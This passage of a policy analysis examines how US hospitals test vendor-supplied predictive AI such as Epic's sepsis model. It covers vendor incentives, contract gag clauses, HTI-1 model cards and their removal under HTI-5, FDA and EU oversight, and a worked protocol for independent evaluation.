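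Most hospitals that use predictive AI have assigned responsibility for evaluating it. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of these hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI, and 74% made more than one group accountable for evaluation. But only 41% included IT staff. A committee can approve a model after reading the vendor's brief, but testing the model requires someone to extract the data.

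A small hospital also has too few patients. Suppose a model catches about 60% of sepsis cases, and the hospital wants to measure this to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of sepsis cases it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

A hospital with 600 sepsis cases a year would collect enough for a check in about two months. One with 40 would need more than two years, and by then the vendor might have replaced the model.

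Bias is harder to test for than accuracy because the hospital needs enough cases in each group. If one group makes up 10% of sepsis patients, getting 92 cases from it takes about 920 sepsis cases in all. The large hospital would need 18 months to see that many, and the small one would need 23 years. This may partly explain why fewer hospitals report testing for bias than for accuracy.

Tuning version 2 poses the same problem, since a hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years to reach Epic's recommended minimum of 35,000. A health system can pool patients from its hospitals and pay one team of analysts for all of them, but an independent hospital has to find another way.

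In a press release quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying models "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. Hospitals with the fewest resources for testing may therefore need it most.

A hospital that pays for a test gets only part of the test's value. If it publishes the result, every other customer can read it for free. Those customers can't rely on it completely, because the same model can perform very differently at another hospital, but each still has some reason to wait for another hospital to run the test first.

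### Tools that come with the record

*Bending the patient safety curve* argues that Epic's first sepsis model spread because it was convenient. Researchers had published more than 1,800 studies of AI programs for predicting sepsis, but hospital systems could not easily adopt most of those programs. Epic included its own model in its EHR package, where hundreds of hospitals could turn it on, although nobody had published a critical evaluation of it.

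An outside product usually has to go through a budget request, a security review and a contract negotiation, and someone may ask for evidence at any of these steps. A model that comes with the EHR can skip some of them because the hospital has already signed the contract and doesn't have to send data to a new supplier.

The surveys fit this account but can't prove it. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, hospitals with AI from their EHR developer used AI for about 2.5 more purposes than other hospitals using AI, after adjustment for hospital characteristics. Among hospitals using AI to draft replies to patients' messages, 77% relied only on their EHR developer. Among those using it to read medical images, which depends less on the EHR, 73% relied only on other sources. Hospitals that are keen on AI may also be more likely to seek out their EHR developer's tools, so the tools may not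 have caused all of the extra use.

Generative AI has spread in the same way, and hospitals have not always tested first. Everson and colleagues report that in 2024, 28% of the hospitals that had done none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI in their EHR. Hospitals that did all three checks were more cautious than those that did one or two. About 40% of the hospitals that did all three already used generative AI, and another 40% planned to start within a year.

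### Epic's honor roll payments

In 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms. The payments came through a programme called the honor roll, which began in 2017, according to a summary of the investigation in Becker's Hospital Review. The algorithms were among the technical upgrades that could help a hospital qualify.

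The programme's full name is the Honor Roll Good Maintenance Grant Program. Temple Health in Philadelphia describes the programme's purpose as encouraging hospitals to maintain their Epic systems and get more out of them. A vendor has ordinary reasons to want this, since customers with up-to-date software are easier to support. Many of the upgrades have nothing to do with AI.

The payments continue. Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* lists eight areas that Epic judges, including ease of use, infrastructure, population health and "staying current". The published list does not say how much any predictive model counts towards the award now. Some of the reported sums are:

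| Recipient | Award year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine | 2018 | $440,000 |
| TidalHealth, Maryland | 2025 | $261,000 |
| NYC Health + Hospitals | 2025 | $748,000 |
| Temple Health | 2026 | $418,000 |

Payments like these could encourage a hospital to turn on a model before testing it, because the award rewards adoption and, judging by its published criteria, does not reward evidence of accuracy. But they probably do not explain most adoption. NYC Health + Hospitals (2025) says that only 17% of eligible organisations made the honor roll in 2024, whereas 90% of hospitals with the market-leading EHR used predictive AI that year. Some hospitals may have tried for the award and missed it, but many presumably had other reasons to adopt AI.

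Receiving credit from Epic did not stop University of Michigan researchers from publishing criticism of its software. The university's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018) reports that the hospital received its award as a credit on its Epic invoices. Three years later, researchers there published the study that did most to damage the reputation of Epic's first sepsis model. One case doesn't show that hospitals elsewhere feel equally free to publish criticism, and Michigan had a large research staff with its own reasons to publish.

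Epic also gives customers Gold Stars for how fully they use its software. At its August 2026 meeting, its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that organisations with more stars tended to do better financially, but that Epic could not say the stars were the cause, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*. She was right to be cautious, since a wealthy hospital can afford more upgrades. But the comparison and the prospect of a grant give hospital executives more encouragement to add features than to have staff test the ones already there.

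### Accuracy figures behind a login

Customers can read Epic's model briefs, so confidentiality does not prevent a hospital from comparing its own result with Epic's. But it does make discrepancies harder for anyone else to notice and ask about.

Even researchers at customer hospitals can struggle to cite the figures. For version 2, Wong and colleagues could cite only their video call with Epic, so readers can't check how many patients Epic tested or which ones it left out. No public document seems to explain why Dutta and colleagues quote a slightly different range.

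Hospitals' own results are mostly as hard to find. An analyst who gets an AUROC of 0.70 would want to know whether other customers also got 0.70, which would suggest a problem with the model, or 0.85, which would suggest a mistake in the local set-up. Without published results, the analyst has to ask colleagues at other hospitals or Epic. Many analysts will reasonably suspect their own data first, and a hospital that is unsure of its result is unlikely to publish it.

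### What contracts can restrict

A software contract may contain a confidentiality clause, which forbids the customer to disclose certain information, or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids public criticism. NextGen, another EHR vendor, acknowledges in a letter to its customers, *Important Communications Condition and Maintenance of Certification Notice*, that some vendors were known to have "gag clauses" of this kind.

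Federal law now limits contract terms that restrict what customers and users say about certified software (ONC, 2022, a fact sheet from the federal office in charge of certification). The rule, 45 CFR 170.403, was issued under the 21st Century Cures Act and applies to developers of government-certified software.

eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* gives the text. A developer may not restrict communication about six subjects: its software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences with it, how they have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health information. For some purposes the protection is complete, even if the user discloses trade secrets. One is reporting a hazard to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation.

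Journals and other hospitals are not on that list, so the developer may still restrict what users tell them about "non-user-facing aspects" of the software, and may protect its intellectual property as far as necessary. It may also restrict what a hospital learned solely from testing a product before release, but not what the hospital learns from the released version.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish an evaluation of a sepsis model. The number of alerts and the share that were false would seem to count as users' experiences, although the rule does not mention accuracy. The vendor could probably forbid the hospital to publish the model's weights, because they are hidden from users. It is less clear whether the vendor could forbid the hospital to quote its confidential brief. A cautious hospital lawyer might advise leaving out the vendor's figures, and then readers could not see the gap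 between the vendor's results and the hospital's.

It is also unclear how far the rule covers a model sold separately from the certified record, or a tool from a company with no certified products. In either case, a hospital would need to check the contract.

The rule forbids developers to enforce clauses that break it. A developer with such a clause in force on 30 June 2020 must remove it when the parties next renew or change the contract. Until then, the developer must notify affected customers each year that it will not enforce the clause.

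The October 2026 deregulatory rule, HTI-5, appears to have left these protections unchanged. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), listed five conditions of certification to change, and the communications condition was not one of them. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* describes the final rule as a narrowed subset of that proposal.

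Researchers whose employer depends on the vendor may hesitate to publish negative results even when they are legally allowed to. STAT reported in 2021 that staff at Epic hospitals might worry that publishing them would complicate the hospital's relationship with the company. This worry can arise without any contract term, and the rule can do little about it. Several Epic customers have still published critical studies, but it is impossible to know how many others decided not to.

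### Whether hospitals can take their business elsewhere

A defender of letting vendors evaluate their own tools could argue that hospitals are sophisticated buyers. They employ doctors and lawyers, can demand evidence before signing, and can leave a vendor whose products disappoint them.

To leave an EHR vendor, a hospital has to move years of records, retrain its staff and rebuild the connections to its laboratories, pharmacies and billing systems. For a large health system, this can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The vendor knows that a hospital would not switch just because a sepsis model had a low PPV.

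Dropping one model is much easier than replacing the EHR. A hospital can turn off a vendor's sepsis alert, keep the EHR and use another tool. Richwine and colleagues found that 68% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from third parties and 55% had models of their own, so EHR vendors do face competition. But rivals don't compete on equal terms, because their tools need the EHR's data and a place on the clinician's screen. Richwine and colleagues also note suggestions that EHR developers may restrict or facilitate outside AI.

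Large systems can also negotiate their contracts. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their software agreements, because many capabilities that certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts. A system with 20 hospitals might negotiate the right to see a model's test results or to export every score. An independent hospital has less bargaining power and is much less likely to have tested its models.

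The American Hospital Association asked the government to keep requiring vendors to disclose how they designed and tested their AI, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to removing standard disclosures because it would leave them with the burden of vetting AI. The objection is partly self-interested, since any buyer would like a supplier to do more of the work, but it still suggests that many hospitals don't expect to get the same information by asking for it.

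The history of the sepsis model is harder to reconcile with the idea that buyers choose tools for their accuracy. Harris Health turned on version 1 a year and a half after the Michigan study and four months after Epic had released a replacement. More than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, although moving to version 2 would not have meant changing suppliers. Some may have had too few patients or analysts to tune version 2, and others may have found version 1 good enough on their own wards. Without published local tests, outsiders cannot tell which organisations had checked how well it worked.

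## What the law requires vendors to disclose and test

Since January 2025, federal rules have required vendors of certified health record software to tell customers how they built and tested the predictive tools they supply with it. The rules allow a vendor to do all the testing itself. The government will end the disclosure requirement on 28 December 2026.

### Why vendors seek certification

Certification of a vendor's product is voluntary. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, sets the criteria, most of which concern how software records, protects and exchanges data.

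Vendors want the certificate because their customers need it. As the National Law Review explains, hospitals and doctors must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme, and those who stay out can face lower payments. By 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified record software, according to survey data cited by ONC and reported by The Legal 500. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every hospital, even though it binds the vendor.

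ONC used this influence to regulate AI through its HTI-1 rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis score qualifies. Vendors did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to disclose certain facts about them.

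### The 31 facts

HTI-1 listed 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, and people in the field often call this list a model card. The attributes covered the tool's developer and funding, intended use, known risks, training data, performance, and plans for monitoring and updates. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

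The items most relevant to a conflict of interest are in the regulation's section on external validation, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)(iv)(B)(6). They include a "description of external validation process" and the "party that conducted the external testing". From these, a hospital could learn whether the vendor, a customer or a university ran the test.

However, Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) notes that the vendor could mark some items as not available. The regulation allowed this for every item about external validation.

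| Information | Could the vendor mark it "not available"? |
|---|---|
| Developer and source of funding | No |
| Rules for including patients in the training data | No |
| Accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| External test: its setting, its method and who ran it | Yes |
| Accuracy on data from another source | Yes |
| Accuracy on local data | Yes |
| Studies of the tool's effect on patients' outcomes | Yes |

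A vendor therefore had to report how its model performed on data like those used to build it, the kind of test most likely to overstate a model's performance. It did not have to test the model on data from elsewhere. Arnold & Porter add that if information for a missing item later existed, the vendor had to make it available. In principle, this made it harder for a vendor to hide a disappointing external test result from its customers. The software also had to let selected users record and change the attributes, so a hospital could add its own results.

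HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse and reduce risks such as inaccuracy, unfairness and harm to patients. They had to publish a summary of their risk management practices and keep both those practices and the source attributes up to date.

### What disclosure could do about a conflict of interest

Conflicts of interest are often hard to see from funding statements alone, as in the eye-imaging studies. Stating who ran the test would help, provided that the statement also disclosed any ties between the tester and the vendor, which the regulation did not require.

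The rule did not require the tester to be independent. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* says vendors had to disclose whether external testing had taken place, which might include a third-party audit. A vendor that tested its own model at a customer's hospital and named itself as the tester would have complied.

The rule also left open the choices that most affect a sepsis model's results. It asked for measures of validity without saying which ones, so a vendor could report an AUROC per stay and leave out the much lower PPV per prediction. It set no standard label for sepsis and no cut-off for late scores. A vendor could therefore answer every question truthfully and still choose the most favourable analysis. A hospital without a statistician would have struggled to use the information as Mintz describes, to decide for itself whether a tool was valid and safe.

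The disclosures were also for users of the software, not the public. When Epic held a video call with Wong and colleagues a month after the disclosure duty began, outside researchers still had no document to cite.

Epic had opposed the transparency requirements when ONC first proposed them, arguing that they would hurt innovation and that the definition of a predictive model should exclude administrative and operational tools (Becker's Hospital Review, *Why Epic is opposing new interoperability, transparency rules*). The American Hospital Association (2023) supported "reasonable algorithmic transparency" as a first step. Each position matched the group's interests, since vendors had to write the disclosures and hospitals received them free.

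It is hard to say whether the rule improved hospitals' decisions. It will have applied for just under two years when it ends, and the latest national figures on local testing are from 2024, before the rule applied.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC published its deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days later, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. It also restores the office's older name, ONC, which replaces the ASTP/ONC used in the official text.

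HTI-5 removes the source attributes, the requirement to let users view and change them, and the risk management duties. The change applies to both predictive tools and simpler tools based on published guidelines. Vendors will no longer have to keep the information and their risk practices under review to stay certified, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Vendors may still do all of this voluntarily.

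The rule also ends the submission of real-world testing plans and limits the reporting of results to criteria for application programming interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data. This probably matters little for anyone worried about clinical AI, because the testing covered interoperability, the ability of systems to exchange and use one another's data. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, required vendors to report the care settings in which they had tested "real world interoperability", the problems they had met and at least one measurement. Vendors ran the tests themselves and could meet the requirement without showing how many patients with sepsis their models had missed.

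Removing the model cards matters more, because they were the only part of certification that covered a predictive tool's accuracy and who had tested it. HTI-5 keeps the separate rule on customers' freedom to discuss their software, so hospitals can still share much of what they find.

### The government's reasons and the objections

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, reports that ONC gave three main reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that when ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and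 the White House's wish to deregulate AI.

The point about clinicians is plausible, since a nurse with an alert on the screen has no time to read about training data. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on the model cards opposed removing them, and that some pointed out that the real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Such a team might open a card only once, before buying the tool, and still make good use of it. A count of how often clinicians opened the cards would include almost none of this use.

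The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of net savings of $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7% a year. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

Hospitals will probably receive little of the savings. The Legal 500 reports that ONC assumes vendors will invest them in new technology instead of lowering prices. Some commenters warned that once certification stopped requiring certain features, vendors might sell them back to customers as optional extras. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for those features and that a separate charge would make the price clearer. That answer is reasonable for most software but less satisfactory for accuracy figures, because a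 buyer needs them before deciding whether the tool is worth buying.

The proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments, including the American Hospital Association's request to keep the disclosures, TechTarget reports. The California Attorney General's office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. In its letter, the office argued that healthcare providers would find it harder to comply with anti-discrimination laws without the cards, according to HealthLeaders, and cited a 2019 study that found racial bias in a widely used hospital algorithm.

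The California argument exposes a weakness in ONC's third reason. The federal nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. To do that, they need to know which patients the vendor trained and tested the model on. HTI-5 leaves this requirement in place but no longer makes vendors supply that information.

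Vendors were more positive. The EHR Association (2026), their trade body, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, although its statement did not mention the model cards. The Legal 500 reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether HTI-6 would require any new disclosures.

### Epic's promise to continue

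On 30 October 2026, two days after ONC published HTI-5, Epic said on LinkedIn that it would keep giving customers its AI transparency documents and evaluation tools, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

There are good reasons to believe this. Epic was writing model briefs years before HTI-1 required anything similar, and it has already produced the newer documents. Large customers would complain if Epic stopped providing them. Epic can also oppose a legal duty to disclose this information and still provide it by choice without contradicting itself.

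But a voluntary document can leave a model's performance unclear, as the brief for version 1 of the sepsis model did. It gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 with no central estimate, and few customers could have guessed from it that University of Michigan researchers would find only 0.63. After 28 December, Epic can decide which facts to include, and certification will no longer require it to name the tester or add missing results when they become available. The promise also covers only Epic. A smaller vendor with weaker evidence has less reason to make a similar promise, and hospitals may find it harder to compare products if each vendor chooses its own format.

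### When the FDA treats sepsis software as a medical device

ONC's argument that AI safety belongs to the FDA works only for tools that the FDA regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
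2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last two conditions are hard for a sepsis alert to meet. In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease did not count as a permitted kind of recommendation, and that software for urgent decisions did not qualify either. Its examples of medical devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, a description that closely fits Epic's sepsis model.

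In January 2026, the FDA replaced this guidance with a version that is more permissive about risk scores and about software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The agency remained stricter about urgent alerts, because a clinician who must act at once has little time to check how the software reached its result. A model that estimates someone's ten-year risk of heart disease therefore has a better case for exemption than one that warns a nurse about sepsis.

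Epic could argue that its model meets the fourth condition because customers can see its inputs. That argument was easier to make for version 1, a weighted sum, than for version 2, which combines many decision trees. Neither version appears to have FDA authorisation, though hundreds of hospitals have used them. Guidance documents are not binding, so the 2022 example did not by itself require Epic to apply for authorisation.

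Prenosis, a company in Chicago, did apply to the FDA. In April 2024, the agency authorised its Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines blood tests, vital signs and other data to estimate whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

The two products do a similar job, but only one has gone through FDA review. The company normally runs or pays for the studies that the FDA examines, so the review does not make the measurement independent. But the FDA's reviewers do not profit from the sale, and they can question the label, ask for more data or refuse authorisation, which is more power than any hospital has over Epic.

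The FDA now faces political pressure to narrow its role. A Senate health committee report reaffirmed that Congress had excluded many decision-support tools from FDA oversight and urged the agency to stay within those limits, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA modernization proposals target AI, digital tools*. Nonalgorithmic notes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for tools the FDA doesn't oversee.

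### The European Union

European law requires an outside assessor more often. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, so a sepsis alert would probably be in one of the upper classes. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

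The notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence, but it does not usually repeat the clinical tests. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the notified body, which creates a smaller conflict of interest. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer collects data on its performance and writes the safety reports.

The EU's AI Act adds to these duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use, keep logs, report serious incidents and run a monitoring plan after launch. They do the monitoring themselves, much as Epic would with its own dashboard, although regulators can demand the records. The Act separately lists some other high-risk systems, including those that sort emergency patients by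 urgency. Providers of these systems can generally do their own assessments unless device law also requires a notified body.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for the separate list and August 2027 for medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Until then, a hospital buying a sepsis model in Europe depends mainly on the device regulation.

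Outside assessment has not produced much independent published evidence, as Antonissen and colleagues found for radiology products certified in Europe. A notified body may have seen good unpublished data, but a hospital cannot check them. The American model cards had gaps, but vendors at least had to let customers see them.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a discussion draft of a bill called the PATIENT AI Act. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the bill would clarify whether the FDA or ONC oversees healthcare AI tools and create a way for the federal government to pay for AI-based services.

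The first part addresses a gap, since ONC has left the safety of algorithms largely to an agency that cannot regulate all of them. Whether it would help buyers depends on what the chosen agency had to require. The second part would make independent testing more important, because a favourable evaluation would be worth more to the company selling an AI tool if Medicare paid for the tool's use.

The draft's prospects are uncertain. Holland & Knight (2026) describes Cassidy as the committee's outgoing chair and reports that Democrats will control the Senate in the new Congress. Someone would have to introduce the bill in that Congress, and the new majority may prefer a different approach.

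## Arrangements for independent measurement

Federal certification does not require an outside test of a clinical AI tool, so hospitals that want independent figures have to arrange for them.

An arrangement can be independent in some respects but not others. A university may run the analysis but use the vendor's definition of sepsis. A hospital may choose its own definition but sign a contract that stops it from publishing the results. The table lists five decisions separately, each of which a seller could control.

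| Decision | Failure that independence prevents | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the label | The seller picks the definition on which its model looks best | Clinicians' time to agree on a rule, analysts' time to code and check it | Experts still disagree about sepsis |
| Who can write to the score log | Someone deletes or recalculates scores once the outcomes are known | Storage and a regular export from the record | The log cannot show whether the model's inputs were correct |
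| Who runs the analysis | The seller tries several cut-offs and reports the best | A statistician and a data engineer | The analyst may have a rival product |
| Who pays | An evaluator goes easy on a client to be hired again | Someone other than the seller has to find the money | A hospital that has already bought the tool may also want good news |
| Who may publish | Poor results stay inside the hospital that found them | Contract negotiation and staff time | The hospital may still choose to say nothing |

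The hospital can separate write access so that no party can change more than one part of the evidence. Otherwise, someone with access to everything could adjust the label until the result looked right, perhaps without realising it. The vendor's software must be able to add scores to the log, because the vendor's model produces them, but it cannot alter them afterwards. The hospital's analysts write the label code without seeing the scores. The evaluator reads the scores and the label code but writes only the results.

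These limits should also apply to hospital staff who argued for buying the tool. They have nothing to sell, but their reputations may depend on how well it works.

A hospital that can afford only part of this should start with the label and the log. A statistician can redo a poor analysis years later if the hospital has kept every score and the code that produced every label, but can't recover scores that were never stored.

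### Payment and the pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that an evaluator's findings depend on who pays comes from factories in India. From 1996, the state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms that the plants chose and paid. The system had safeguards on paper. The state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

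Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year randomized trial of a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
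- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a full audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

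Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually were.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more accurately at plants under the new one. Since the firms were the same, the difference came from the system. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

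The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings, and if plants could choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to clinical AI, because plants in Gujarat had a single legal limit to stay under and many auditors seem to have made up numbers. Nobody has shown that results were made up for any sepsis model. But the incentive to please a paying client exists outside factory audits too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

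A hospital version of the Gujarat system would need a fund that assigns evaluators, pays them a flat fee and has a second team repeat one evaluation in five. Repeat checks would be easier in hospitals because a second statistician could work from the same stored scores and outcomes. In Gujarat, a plant's emissions could change before the engineers arrived to recheck them.

The fund need not be large by industry standards. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) puts US spending on health IT at about $46 billion, with roughly 10% going to the leading EHR vendors. A 1% levy on those vendors' share would raise about $46 million. Vendors would probably pass the cost on to hospitals, but they would no longer choose their evaluator. No such fund seems to exist for clinical AI.

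### One sepsis model, from protocol to publication

Suppose a hospital with 30,000 adult encounters a year is considering a vendor's sepsis model. The numbers below are invented, but a hospital with a few analysts could carry out each step.

1. The hospital writes a protocol before anyone sees a score. It chooses Sepsis-3 as the label, with a written rule for onset, and an alert threshold of 25. An alert counts as correct only if it comes before onset and before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. A later alert counts as false. The protocol also states what would be good enough: the model must catch at least half of all sepsis cases in time, with no more than ten false alerts for each correct one. The hospital files a dated copy in a public registry.

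2. The model runs silently for six months, covering 15,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of Epic's model in this way and, as Dutta and colleagues report, kept the same model version throughout.

3. The system writes every score to an append-only log, which accepts new rows but no changes to old ones. Each row holds the encounter, the time, the score and the model's version number. Anyone who needs to correct a score adds another row. Each night the hospital computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry, and sends it to an outside party.

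In this example, the vendor updates the model after four months. The old version catches 114 of 300 sepsis cases in time (38%), and the new one catches 66 of 150 (44%). Chance could easily explain the difference, but without version numbers the hospital would not know it had tested two models.

4. The hospital's analysts compute the labels from its data warehouse, a copy of the record that it keeps for reporting. They find 450 cases of sepsis. Doctors then read a random sample of charts to check the code. Dutta and colleagues checked 35, which is enough to catch gross mistakes. But even if all 35 were right, the true error rate could still be about 8%. With 150 correct charts, the figure would be about 2%.

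5. The evaluator shows the analysis code to the vendor, which can comment on it but not change it. This is the best answer to the objection that the vendor knows the data best. Its engineers might notice, for instance, that the code misses antibiotics that the emergency department records in a different table. The evaluator would correct the code and note the change, all before matching scores to labels. If the vendor proposes another analysis after seeing the results, the evaluator can report it as an addition to the planned one.

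6. The evaluator matches the scores to the labels. The model flags 1,450 encounters, 1,200 of them without sepsis. Of the other 250, it flags 180 before any treatment order and 70 afterwards. It misses 200 cases, including 70 patients who had no usable score before onset.

| | Rule in the protocol | More lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases counted | 450 | 380, leaving out those with no usable score |
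| Correct alerts | 180 | 250, counting any alert before onset |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 66% |
| PPV | 12% | 17% |

The model passes the test on false alerts, with about seven for each correct one, but fails on sensitivity. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 66%. Because the protocol is dated, readers can see which rule the hospital chose in advance.

7. The hospital publishes the protocol, the code and the results. The contract for the test should say so in advance, and should expressly let the hospital print the vendor's own figures beside its own, since federal law may not protect that. The vendor could have 30 days to point out errors and the right to add a reply, but no veto. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys. If it later decides to publish nothing, the entry in the registry will at least show that a test took place.

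The protocol still involves judgement. Another hospital might count the 70 late alerts as useful. If it said so in its own protocol, readers could compare the two results and know why they differ.

### Switching the alerts on and off at random

A silent test measures accuracy. To find out whether the alerts help patients, the hospital has to show them in some cases and hide them in others, chosen at random.

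MetroHealth randomized individual patients. This is efficient, but a doctor who sees alerts on half the patients may start to look harder at the rest. The alternative is to randomize whole wards. Each week a computer decides at random whether each ward will see alerts, and the software still computes and stores scores either way. Doctors then work under one rule at a time, but the trial needs more patients because those on the same ward tend to resemble one another.

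Alerts can influence who gets a diagnosis of sepsis, so the comparison should include every patient whose score passed the threshold, whatever the diagnosis. A patient whose stay spans a switch belongs to the group that applied when the score first passed the threshold.

The hospital in the example flags about 2,900 encounters a year. Suppose it wants to know whether alerts raise the share of flagged patients who receive antibiotics within three hours from 20% to 25%. It needs about 1,090 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take nine months of alerts in total. This calculation does not account for similarities among patients on the same ward. More antibiotics are not necessarily better, so doctors who do not know which alerts were visible should also count how many patients received antibiotics without having an infection.

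Measuring an effect on deaths takes much longer. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 8% to 7% would require almost 11,000 flagged patients in each group. The hospital would need seven and a half years to reach that number, whereas ten hospitals of the same size could do it together in nine months.

Neither the vendor nor the ward staff should be able to change the random schedule, and the log should record each switch. An outside panel should watch the results and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. The hospital could later use the same method to compare a new version of the model with the old one, if the vendor allows both to run.

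### Who could do the work

| Body | Does it test the tool on the hospital's own patients? | Its own possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes | It may want its purchase to succeed |
| A network of hospitals | Yes, at each member | Members may depend on the same vendor |
| An academic centre | At its own hospital, or elsewhere by agreement | It may build rival models |
| An assurance laboratory | Usually not | It needs repeat business from whoever pays |
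| An accreditor | No, it inspects the hospital's procedures | It needs hospitals to keep applying |
| Government | Rarely | Vendors lobby it |

A hospital has patient charts and clinicians to check them, but often few other resources for testing an AI tool. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, has a data team test every new AI product before use. One of its medical leaders said in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* that this took a great deal of work and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems. In the same article, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no American health system capable of the validation needed. Several health systems have since measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model well, so his view was too pessimistic about accuracy, but it is closer to the truth for constant monitoring of dozens of tools.

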